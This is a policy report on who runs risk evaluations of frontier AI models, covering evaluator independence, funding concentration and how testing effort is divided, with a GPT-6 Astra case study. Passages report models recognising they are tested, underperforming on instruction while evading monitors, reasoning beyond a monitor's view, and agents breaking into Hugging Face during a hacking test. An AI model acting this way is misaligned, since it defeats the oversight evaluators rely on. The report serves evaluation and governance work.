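# Who Tests Frontier AI Models for Risk: Evaluator Diversity, Independence and Incentives

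## What risk evaluations of frontier AI models are and who carries them out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Before releasing a model, these developers test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers without human help. They also look for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users or exceeding instructions, and check whether the model's safeguards hold. Tests and investigations of this sort are called risk evaluations. A small number of outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, also run them, usually at the developer's invitation. The results affect whether and when a model is released, and with what restrictions. The practice is only a few years old,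 and evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* in September 2026 said that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports must contain.

The simplest evaluation is a set of exam questions. Domain experts write the questions and a marking scheme, and a second AI model often marks the answers. A more demanding kind gives the model tools and a goal, such as finding a string of text hidden in a target computer. Evaluators also pay experts to spend days trying to get dangerous help out of a model, or run "uplift" studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only an internet search. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, uses all of these methods. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking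 and reporting, and the deepest investigations take several weeks.

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to draw it out. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and it involves better prompts, repeated attempts, software tools and extra training on similar tasks. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, so evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer anything.

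### One model's path: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its documents allow a fairly close reconstruction of what happened before that date.

Testing starts before a model is released. Training produces a series of saved snapshots, or checkpoints, which at first only the developer's own staff can use. OpenAI did not let its staff use Astra widely until the model had passed a round of tests on its behaviour. In August, when Astra was possibly approaching the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework (its written policy on which safeguards different test results require), the company said that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", chosen by OpenAI, would test the model.

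Developers also evaluate their own models. OpenAI's framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for each category of risk. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only the goal. OpenAI writes these definitions, chooses the tests used as proxies for them and sets the scores that count as a warning.

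OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio, above both the human expert average of 22.1% and a warning line of 31%. Astra exceeded the line on three of four such tests, though on one of them only because OpenAI cautiously counts a refusal as a correct answer. It stayed below the line on all four tests for the Critical level in biology. Three of those tests were new, and OpenAI says their lines were difficult to set; it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. After 29 hours it had a working exploit against a build that turned out to lack some production defences, and after 12 more hours it had one against the official release. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity,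 High in biology and chemistry, and below High in the ability to speed up AI research.

Outside evaluators also tested pre-release versions, and OpenAI included summaries of their results in the card. The model scored 57.8% when SecureBio ran its own virology test, close to OpenAI's figure. SecureBio had agreed to five business days but received four, according to a disclosure that NPR found, and it cut the scope of its work to fit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI tested whether a monitor could follow what the model was doing by reading its written reasoning, and found that Astra could do far more without writing anything down. UK AISI ran out of time before finishing the tests in which the model acts on its own.

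The internal and external cyber results differ somewhat. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's own specialists saw Astra break into a hardened browser and an operating-system kernel. The difference could be due to different targets or to longer runs, since OpenAI let the model work for more than a day with up to 64 helper agents. Either way, the more alarming finding came from the developer, so in-house tests do not always make a product look better.

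OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, which contains details the company considers too useful to attackers to publish. That report informed a recommendation from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The outside evaluators supplied evidence, but OpenAI's leadership made the final decision. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced both the Critical rating and OpenAI's belief that the safeguards were sufficient for release, two days before the public could read most of the evidence.

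The evidence came in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. The developer writes the card, including the passages about outside tests, and can change it later. By the end of September OpenAI had clarified what its behaviour tests could establish, removed a comparison chart that it thought confusing and corrected a set of health scores after finding a misconfigured test. The public also sees less than some official reviewers do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many test details with specific outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, and argues for letting more reviewers see them.

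### Three forms of outside assessment

SecureBio and Irregular brought their own tests to Astra. Outside evaluators do not always have that much freedom. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides the company's external testing into three forms.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own finding about a model's capability. OpenAI arranged a set of these evaluations for GPT-5, on subjects including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Some teams could read the model's raw reasoning, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

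In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiment and outsiders criticise it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download and retrain. To find out whether a malicious user could make the model dangerous, OpenAI tried to retrain it that way itself, and outside reviewers examined the procedure and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest. OpenAI said it didn't ask the outsiders to run the experiment because few organisations other than the large developers have the infrastructure to do so. This is plausible, but the arrangement meant that the reviewers could judge only the work OpenAI had chosen to do and show them.

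The third form is expert probing, which adds judgement about realism that an exam cannot provide. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology specialists a helpful-only model and had them try out their own attack scenarios. The specialists then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used their scores as one of several inputs to its assessment, and the specialists did not produce a separate verdict on the model.

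### The main evaluators

Seven organisations come up repeatedly in accounts of this work, and their legal forms differ. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, saying that a nonprofit would struggle to meet demand for its work. Apollo specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and it tested OpenAI's o1 for this before release. Transluce leads the *AI Evaluator Forum*, a network of evaluation organisations, and describes itself in the forum's launch notice as a nonprofit laboratory building public tools for understanding AI systems. The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, and SecureBio builds its own rules on it.

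| Evaluator | Legal form | Speciality |
|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit | What AI agents can do unaided; whether developers could lose control of them |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation, formerly nonprofit | Scheming and deception |
| SecureBio | US nonprofit | Biological risk |
| Transluce | US nonprofit | Tools for examining model behaviour |
| Irregular | Private company | Hacking ability and AI security |
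| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute | Misuse, autonomy, strength of safeguards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government centre | National-security risks, including cyber and biological |

METR has the longest history in this field. Beth Barnes, a researcher who left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, founded it that year and at first worked alone. TIME reported in March 2024 that she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests, and she expected to be more effective as an outside critic. The project began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in December 2023. It first investigated whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and use it to spread copies of itself.

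ARC Evals became known for testing GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The testing conditions were poor by today's standards. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of the model, but not the final version or a way to train the model further. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that ARC would need both to judge the released model's risky abilities reliably. Many readers still concluded that an outside body had checked and approved GPT-4. METR later corrected them, writing that it "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude", Anthropic's model. It described the work as informal pilots done under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to share its findings with outsiders and no formal expectation that they would affect release.

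Access has improved a good deal since then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a report for which METR researchers used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies were using them.

### Evaluation, audit and independence

METR's correction depends on the difference between an evaluation and an audit, which public debate often overlooks. An evaluation finds something out about a model or a company's safeguards, while an audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and reports whether they meet it. Unlike an auditor, an evaluator can usefully publish a score without a pass mark. The voluntary document that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 blurs this distinction by committing them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".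 UK AISI has warned against treating evaluations as certificates, because the science is too new to support confident claims that a system is safe.

Both kinds of work depend on independence from the developer's control, which has four aspects: funding, access, publication and staff. Funding covers who pays the evaluator and whether it needs the next contract. Access covers which version of the model the evaluator gets, for how long and with what supporting information. Publication covers who can block or cut the report. OpenAI, for example, reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish. Staff matter because people who once worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or share an office with its employees may find it harder to be blunt.

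Calling an evaluator simply "independent" is not very informative, because an evaluator can be strong on one strand and weak on another. METR relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses a lot of their free computing credit. It has disclosed that this credit and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. UK AISI is publicly funded but still ran short of time on Astra.

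The case for using outside evaluators rests partly on conflict of interest, since a developer that tests its own product has a commercial stake in the result. Even a scrupulous team can also miss failures it did not think of. Outsiders examine different risks and bring knowledge that an AI company may lack, and a government institute can also draw on secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. The developers accept much of this. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of developers, says that such assessments can add "robust methodological independence", though it recommends them only "where appropriate". Governments also need to anticipate developments in AI, which has little to do with policing the companies. The gpt-oss review is decent evidence that outside criticism can change a developer's work,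 though the account of it is OpenAI's own.

Outside and in-house testers face the same technical limits. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, since better prompts or longer runs may bring out more, as OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card. Scores can also be too high. In one exercise, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that. A model's ability to recognise a test and adjust its behaviour is harder to fix. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that Apollo had found signs that Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide it, the monitors mostly missed it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing this of its own accord. The timing of tests also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking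 test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators placed inside the companies and would be a natural candidate for the job, but its argument about timing applies whoever does the testing.

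## How few outside evaluators there are and how much they have in common

A model that recognises a test can fool every evaluator who relies on that kind of test. The value of outside testing therefore depends on the number of evaluators and on whether they would all make the same mistake.

### The outside share of published tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the most systematic count. The researchers traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation responsible and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or slightly more than two per card. They describe outside evaluation as thin. The same outside organisations appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

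The funding comes repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the researchers found it significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. In a test of this kind, a computer usually assigns funders to evaluators at random thousands of times and records how often the result is as concentrated as the real funding. If that rarely happens, the overlap is probably not due to chance in a small sample. This is a fairly easy test to pass, though, because funders differ enormously in wealth and in how much they care about AI, so real funding ought to be more concentrated than random assignment would make it. A significant result also doesn't show how far the concentration exceeds chance or whether it does any harm.

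The 68% figure counts evaluations, so it gives a multiple-choice test that runs overnight the same weight as an investigation lasting weeks. It also depends on what "internal" means, because developers often run tests that somebody else wrote. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a nonprofit's comparison of developers' safety practices, names several outside organizations behind Anthropic's biology tests. SecureBio appears repeatedly, alongside the consultancy Deloitte, Signature Science, FutureHouse and Faculty. Outside experts therefore contribute more to developers' own testing than the 68% figure suggests, although the developer still runs the tests and interprets the scores.

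Disclosure is the bigger uncertainty, because the researchers could map only the ties that evaluators and funders make public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors. If those assessors are unfamiliar organisations, the real network is wider than the visible one, but undisclosed funding could equally make it narrower.

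Developers hold the private information an evaluator needs, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that this lets them largely decide what to assess, who does it and who pays. A developer that has already vetted one evaluator's staff and security has good reason to use it again, so the same names recur.

Developers also have little obligation to seek a second opinion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 25% for replication by third parties, because OpenAI commits to working with outsiders only when it decides that a release warrants deeper testing. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded one company whose only tests for deception were run by Apollo Research, so the company had no results of its own to compare with Apollo's.

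### How many people, and where

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations together employ only a few hundred full-time staff focused on frontier AI. They estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo 15 to 20. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, so one government institute makes up a large part of the field. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has substantially fewer resources. These figures date from January 2026 and are approximate.

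Most of the private organisations are in the United States or the United Kingdom, including all eight that founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025: Transluce, METR, SecureBio, the policy research organisation RAND, the auditing institute AVERI, the Princeton research group HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs.

Government efforts are more geographically spread out. An international network of AI safety institutes, set up in 2024, includes Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In July 2025, all of these members except the US announced a joint exercise in testing AI agents.

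China is the largest gap, as Brundage and colleagues know of no Chinese model that a third party tested before release. They note that the Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework mentions outside auditing, and suggest that the lack of testing may be due more to a shortage of evaluators than to political opposition. A foreign evaluator would still face Chinese rules on moving data abroad, and American restrictions create similar obstacles in the other direction.

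This count covers organisations that look for severe risks, often with private access. Many more academics and campaign groups study AI products from the outside, which brings the total well above a few hundred people, but most of them lack the access that METR or UK AISI has. A 2026 study listed by MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, compared developers' own reports with third-party evaluations on social impacts such as bias and environmental harm. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than the developers did. Only the developers could report authoritatively on where their data came from or what their infrastructure cost, but they tended to leave this out unless disclosing it helped to sell the product or satisfy a rule.

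### Measuring concentration

A simple headcount of organisations can mislead, because one of them may do most of the work. Economists deal with the same problem in markets by adding up the squares of the market shares. If evaluator *i* carries out a share *s*ᵢ of all evaluations, concentration is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

and 1/H is the effective number of evaluators. Five evaluators with 20% each give H = 0.2 and an effective number of 5. If one has 60% and the other four have 10% each, H rises to 0.4 and the effective number falls to 2.5, although five names still appear in the system cards.

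If a developer's own staff run 68% of the evaluations in its system card, that share alone contributes 0.68², or about 0.46, to H. Even if a hundred outside organisations split the rest, the effective number could not exceed 2.2.

The effective number of evaluators can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from shares of testing or shares of funding. If ten evaluators do equal amounts of testing but all depend on one donor, the effective number is 10 by testing and 1 by funding. Both figures are useful because the donor's withdrawal would threaten all ten evaluators at once.

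### Why similar methods reduce the value of extra evaluators

Even ten evaluators with ten separate donors may add little if they all test in the same way. The following calculation illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose that *n* evaluators each estimate the same quantity, such as how much a model raises a novice's chance of completing a laboratory procedure. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of *r*. When *r* is 0, one evaluator's mistake reveals nothing about another's, and when *r* is 1 they all make exactly the same mistake. The variance of their average is

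σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the evaluators were fully independent, *m* of them would bring the variance down to σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent evaluators that the group is really worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When evaluators' errors overlap heavily, making the evaluators more different helps far more than adding more of them. With five evaluators and a correlation of 0.6, m is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Doubling the group to ten raises m only to about 1.6, and it can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many are added. Two evaluators with unrelated errors would have an m of 2. Keeping the original five but cutting their correlation to 0.2 would raise m to about 2.8.

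Evaluators are often searching for a danger, where one success is enough, and don't usually average their results. Shared methods do even more damage to a search than to an average. Suppose each of five evaluators would miss a certain dangerous ability half the time. If their misses are independent, all five miss it about 3% of the time. But if three-fifths of each evaluator's misses come from a single cause that affects everyone, such as the model recognising that it is in a test, all five miss it about 30% of the time, even though no evaluator has become worse.

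According to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), Apollo and AVERI warned that models' growing awareness of being tested could invalidate evaluation results. They proposed that evaluators get access to a model's internal workings instead of relying on its answers.

OpenAI and SecureBio got nearly the same virology scores for GPT-6 Astra, but both used SecureBio's test. The match is good evidence that neither made a large error in running or marking the test. It isn't evidence that the questions are a good guide to what a would-be attacker needs.

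### What different kinds of evaluator could catch

The Apollo and AVERI proposal is an example of diversity of method. An evaluator who reads a model's internal activity might notice that it is deliberately underperforming, which a question-and-answer test would miss. A wet-laboratory trial with human volunteers could show that an exam rewards knowledge nobody can put into practice.

Food safety offers a useful comparison. Farmers test raw milk, processors test it again on arrival, and regulators take random samples along the supply chain. Brundage and colleagues observe that if testers at one stage miss contamination, those at another are likely to catch it, because they use different methods and have different incentives.

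AI evaluators already differ in their methods, but often in unhelpful ways. They use different scoring rules and different definitions of a dangerous ability, so two reports on the same model may be impossible to compare. Government institutes have begun to publish shared guidance through their network. UK AISI says this includes advice on how to refine elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities), what logs to keep and how to track down common bugs. The guidance should prevent many careless errors, but it could also spread a mistake if the recommended elicitation method misses something. A sensible compromise would be for evaluators to agree on how to report results while still choosing different tests.

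A tester's academic discipline affects which failures they think to look for. A computer scientist may write a biology question that any virologist could answer from memory, and a virologist may not think to attack the software around the model. Social scientists and safety engineers would ask about the people using the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites an argument that safety arises from interactions within a wider social and technical system, so nobody can infer it from a model's performance alone. A team of only machine-learning researchers could measure a model accurately and still overlook how a hospital or a bank will use it.

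An evaluator's country matters partly because of language. A safeguard tuned mostly on English may fail in Swahili or Korean, and evaluators who work in those languages are more likely to find out. Governments also know different things about attackers and have different interests. An American institute may be slower than a Japanese one to criticise a leading American developer, and could be quicker to criticise that developer's foreign rivals.

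Different funders could catch problems that a single funder would neglect. A funder usually has a view about which problems deserve money, and the evaluators it supports will tend to work on those. *USD1 Billion Grant to GiveWell*, a forum post about a charity evaluator, largely shares the concern that one dominant funder with a single mindset can spread one error through a whole system, but considers it more likely that some kinds of work will get too little money. Underfunding seems the more plausible danger for AI evaluation as well.

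More funders would not help much if they all reacted to the same information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) models investors, foundations and government agencies as allocating money based on benchmark scores, market adoption, media sentiment and past incidents. They could therefore all miss a risk that has not yet made the news. Public and private funding are also less separate than they appear. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says that CAISI, UK AISI and the EU's AI Office need to subcontract or rely on outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates, and it made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen this kind of work. A regulator and a nonprofit may therefore rely on the same few specialists.

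Outlook is harder to define. It covers evaluators' assumptions about which harms are most serious, how much evidence should stop a release and who should have to provide it. Someone who rejects those assumptions can notice that a technically sound test measures the wrong thing.

### Whether the field shares one outlook

Some critics think that nearly all the main evaluators share those assumptions. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay from within the AI safety community, treats METR, Apollo and UK AISI as a single group. Its main complaint is that evaluators accept that companies may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, when companies should have to show that their systems are safe. It also argues that evaluators concentrate on deployment when much of the risk lies in development. Critics outside that community often suspect that evaluators have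 inherited the priorities of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters have long funded AI safety work.

Some evidence suggests that outside evaluators are closely connected. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists people from METR, Apollo and Transluce as authors, so the people who do the testing are also helping to write the proposals for how testing should work. This overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few hundred people, but it may leave few people in a position to make unpopular criticisms.

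The same author list also weakens the claim. It includes people from UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The paper also states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in it. UK AISI answers to a government, and Irregular sells security services. The complaint about deployment has also become less accurate. METR's first Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to intentionally cause harm inside the companies developing them.

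The evaluators probably agree on which harms matter most, since their work with private access centres on weapons, hacking and deception. It is much less clear that they would reach the same verdict on a given model, and their common ties are weak evidence that they would. A better test would be to give two teams with openly different outlooks the same model, access and amount of time, and compare their reports.

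### The case for a few strong evaluators

A serious argument against widening the field quickly is that good evaluators are scarce and a bad evaluation can be worse than none. In a variation on the earlier averaging example, one strong evaluator has a typical error of 1 unit, while five weaker ones each have a typical error of 2. If the weaker evaluators' errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 0.9, slightly better than the strong evaluator alone. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the typical error of their average rises to 1.2, which is worse than the strong evaluator's.

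The comparison is probably too favorable to the weak evaluators. Poor elicitation lowers a model's scores, so inexperienced teams will all tend to underestimate its risk, and averaging their results won't correct that shared error. A developer could then cite ten reports that found no danger, even if all ten had missed it for the same reason.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a January 2025 memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes nine criteria for deciding who should develop a given evaluation. It applies them in two steps to find candidates who are both capable and suitable. An AI developer may have the most skill and information but also a conflict of interest, while a newcomer may be independent but lack skill and information.

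Developers also have a reason to limit access, because each new evaluator adds people who might leak a developer's secrets. Evaluators take a risk too, since a developer that sees their private questions could train a model on them and make the test worthless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do not adequately protect the privacy of either side, and that they protect evaluators especially poorly. The problem is likely to grow, as Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, expects tighter security requirements to make third-party access harder.

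A small number of trusted organisations can also do work that a large number could not. For its risk report, one METR team could investigate the same questions inside four companies. The companies seem very unlikely to give twenty teams comparable access.

The history of older testing industries suggests that some concentration will last. Brundage and colleagues describe how a handful of large firms dominate consumer product testing, even though startups appear every year to deal with new hazards. Each large firm can use the same laboratories, engineers and accreditations for many kinds of product. There is some reason for optimism about skills, since enough demand for testing eventually produced qualified testers in these industries.

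The argument from expertise is a strong reason not to give sensitive access to anyone who asks, but a weaker defence of the present field, because a few capable organisations could still use different methods and draw on different funders. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting where one organisation lacks the necessary range of skills. A trusted evaluator could bring in virologists, or a team that tests in Swahili, and supervise their work under its own security arrangements, so the developer would not have to vet a new organisation each time. However, the lead evaluator would still choose the specialists and frame the questions, so this would diversify methods and disciplines more than outlooks.

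## How testing effort is divided among risks

Each developer chooses tests for its own models, and each evaluator chooses what to specialise in. No institution looks across all this testing and moves effort between areas such as biology and hacking to where it would help most. Most of these choices are sensible individually, but together they leave some risks with many tests and others with almost none.

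### Who chooses what to test

Developers have the most influence, because they control access to unreleased models. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on outside assessment leaves each developer to bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer will usually look for signals that matter under its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that nine of 12 developers monitor only two to four kinds of risk, and that most do not explain their choice. Nearly all scored 0% for efforts to identify new kinds of risk. If a framework omits a risk, it sets no threshold that a bad test result could cross, so the developer has little reason to invite the test.

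European rules push developers towards the same short list. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of human control over AI, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose. But compliance is much easier to check for the four named risks, so I expect them to receive most of the effort.

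Evaluators choose what to test based on their expertise and their grants, so a team of virologists will propose a virology test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that 11 recipients had received a total of more than $5 million. The fund had called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. These priorities are reasonable, but an evaluator with an idea outside them would have had to seek funding elsewhere.

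Even evaluators who want to fill gaps in testing may not know where they are, because developers keep many of their tests private and confidentiality agreements can stop outsiders from telling each other what they have tested. A team may spend weeks on a question that another team has already answered. Founders Pledge says public bodies can also be "left to duplicate each other's work".

### Crowded and neglected risks

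Testing described in developers' published reports overlaps most on biology and hacking. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in spring 2025, and all three described chemical and biological tests. Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 also overlapped with OpenAI's own, as SecureBio and Irregular covered virology and hacking. The work by UK AISI and Apollo bears on loss of control. None of these results concerned manipulation, the remaining risk on the EU's list.

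Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, appear to have the opposite bias. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted about 195,000 benchmark questions under the four EU risks. Manipulation accounted for 88.2% of them, CBRN for 1.7%, cyber offence for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%. The researchers found no questions on whether a model could do AI research.

The manipulation figure is misleading, however, because about 94% of the questions in that category test whether a model makes things up or shows discriminatory bias. Inventing a legal citation is a serious fault, but it reveals little about whether a model could persuade large numbers of voters. Without the questions on fabrication and bias, manipulation would have about 11,000, or under 6% of the original total. The low figures for weapons and hacking may understate the testing done, because evaluators often keep dangerous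 questions private, and one long hacking exercise may reveal more than a thousand exam questions. The count is good evidence that public benchmarks are a poor guide to the four risks, but it doesn't reliably show how much total effort each risk receives.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) tries to make the public part of this evidence easier to see. It takes 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks, links each benchmark to specific harms, and links those harms to the four EU risks. It also measures the overlap between pairs of questions, so that near-copies don't count twice, and caps the number of questions from each benchmark. An evaluator could use a tool like this to find risks with few public questions, but not to learn what METR or a government institute has already tested in private.

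Some of the largest gaps concern how evaluators test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed the research at each stage of managing AI risk and named several:

- Developers' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They pay less systematic attention to the tools, permissions and setting that a customer might give it.
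- Most assessments examine one model alone, and tests of many agents interacting remain underdeveloped.
- Few evaluations involve representative numbers of human participants, and developers often do too little to measure how much a model improves a person's abilities, including at hacking.
- Researchers still struggle to predict real-world harm from test results, partly because many harms appear only after other companies build a model into their products.

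This is a literature review, so it does not show how many tests of each kind exist. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a topic with few listed problems may be one that nobody has explored. Still, the list is what one would expect given the incentives. Trials with people are slow and expensive, and an evaluator with a few days of access will choose a test that fits in that time. The gap in multi-agent testing looks more serious since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

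Testing for social harms is divided differently. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), an earlier version of the study that MCML listed, found 248 sources of evaluation results published after models' release. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers and 20 from both. Nobody planned this, but outsiders filled much of the gap that developers left because anyone can test a released chatbot for bias. Outsiders can't fill gaps in the same way when a test requires an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

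### What a better allocation could achieve

An example shows how much the division of effort can matter. Suppose a model has two hidden flaws, one in biology and one in cybersecurity, and five teams are available to look for them. Each team has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in the area it examines. If *n* independent teams examine the same area, the chance that they all miss the flaw is (1/2)ⁿ.

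| Teams on biology | Teams on cybersecurity | Chance of missing the biology flaw | Chance of missing the cyber flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 6% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 12.5% | 25% |

If all five teams work on biology, they have a 100% chance of missing the cybersecurity flaw. Moving one team to cybersecurity lowers that chance by 50 percentage points and raises the chance of missing the biology flaw by about 3 points. Moving a second team lowers the chance of missing the cybersecurity flaw by another 25 points and raises the chance of missing the biology flaw by about 6 more. With three teams on biology and two on cybersecurity, the chance of missing at least one flaw is about 34%.

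This assumes that the two flaws would be equally harmful, but dividing the teams is still best even if one flaw is much more harmful than the other. If the biology flaw were between four and 16 times as harmful, the best split would be four teams on biology and one on cybersecurity. Putting all five on biology would be best only above 16 times. The same ratios apply if one flaw is more likely to exist than the other, since what matters is likelihood multiplied by harm.

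The assumption about skill is weaker, because biologists will not find software flaws half the time. If two biology teams each had only a 5% chance of finding the cyber flaw, moving them to cyber testing would lower the chance of missing it by about 10 points but raise the chance of missing the biology flaw by about 9, for little net benefit. In the short run, an uneven allocation may therefore be the best use of the people available. Over several years, a shortage of skills justifies it less, because funders can pay for training and new teams.

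The teams may also share blind spots, which would make crowding even less useful. If they share errors to the same degree as in the earlier example, three teams all miss the biology flaw about 32% of the time and five all miss it about 30% of the time, so the last two add almost nothing. Moving those two to cybersecurity would cut the chance of a miss there from 100% to about 36%.

The example also assumes that one discovery is enough and that somebody acts on it. If a developer would dismiss a single report, or if teams often raise false alarms, having a second team test for the same risk is more useful than the table indicates.

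### Why good shared tests lack funders

A hard, reliable test set that everyone could use would save evaluators from each building their own. But it is close to what economists call a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they paid for it, so developers and evaluators would each prefer that someone else fund it. A developer that paid for an excellent biology test would be giving it to its competitors, and the results might give the developer a reason to delay its own next release. An evaluator would rather spend its grant on findings that carry its name.

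In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model investment in benchmarks. A valid benchmark is worth V to society and costs C to make, so society does best when V − C is as large as possible. A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value, so it maximises αV − C and invests too little.

The shortfall can be large. As an invented example, suppose that spending *I* million dollars on a test set creates 4√*I* million dollars of value. The best investment for society is then $4 million, which creates $8 million of value. A producer that captures a quarter of the value would do best to spend only $250,000, a sixteenth as much.

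Test sets also wear out much faster than ordinary public goods such as street lighting. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question distinguishes between the best AI systems only while its difficulty is close to what they can do, and it becomes less useful still as it leaks into training data. Someone must keep paying for replacements, which become more expensive as models improve because fewer experts can write them. The evidence that these experts are scarce comes from micro1, a platform that supplies them and so benefits if people believe they are scarce, but the argument about underinvestment does not depend on those data.

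The AI Safety Fund is the industry's partial answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that the fund had supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the exam used on Astra, and a set of questions on dangerous bacteria. One grant produced a test that several developers and evaluators can use, which is what a shared fund should do. But the fund is small and may not last. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. Governments usually fund public goods, but a public funder would also have to choose which risks to cover.

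### Choosing who should develop a test

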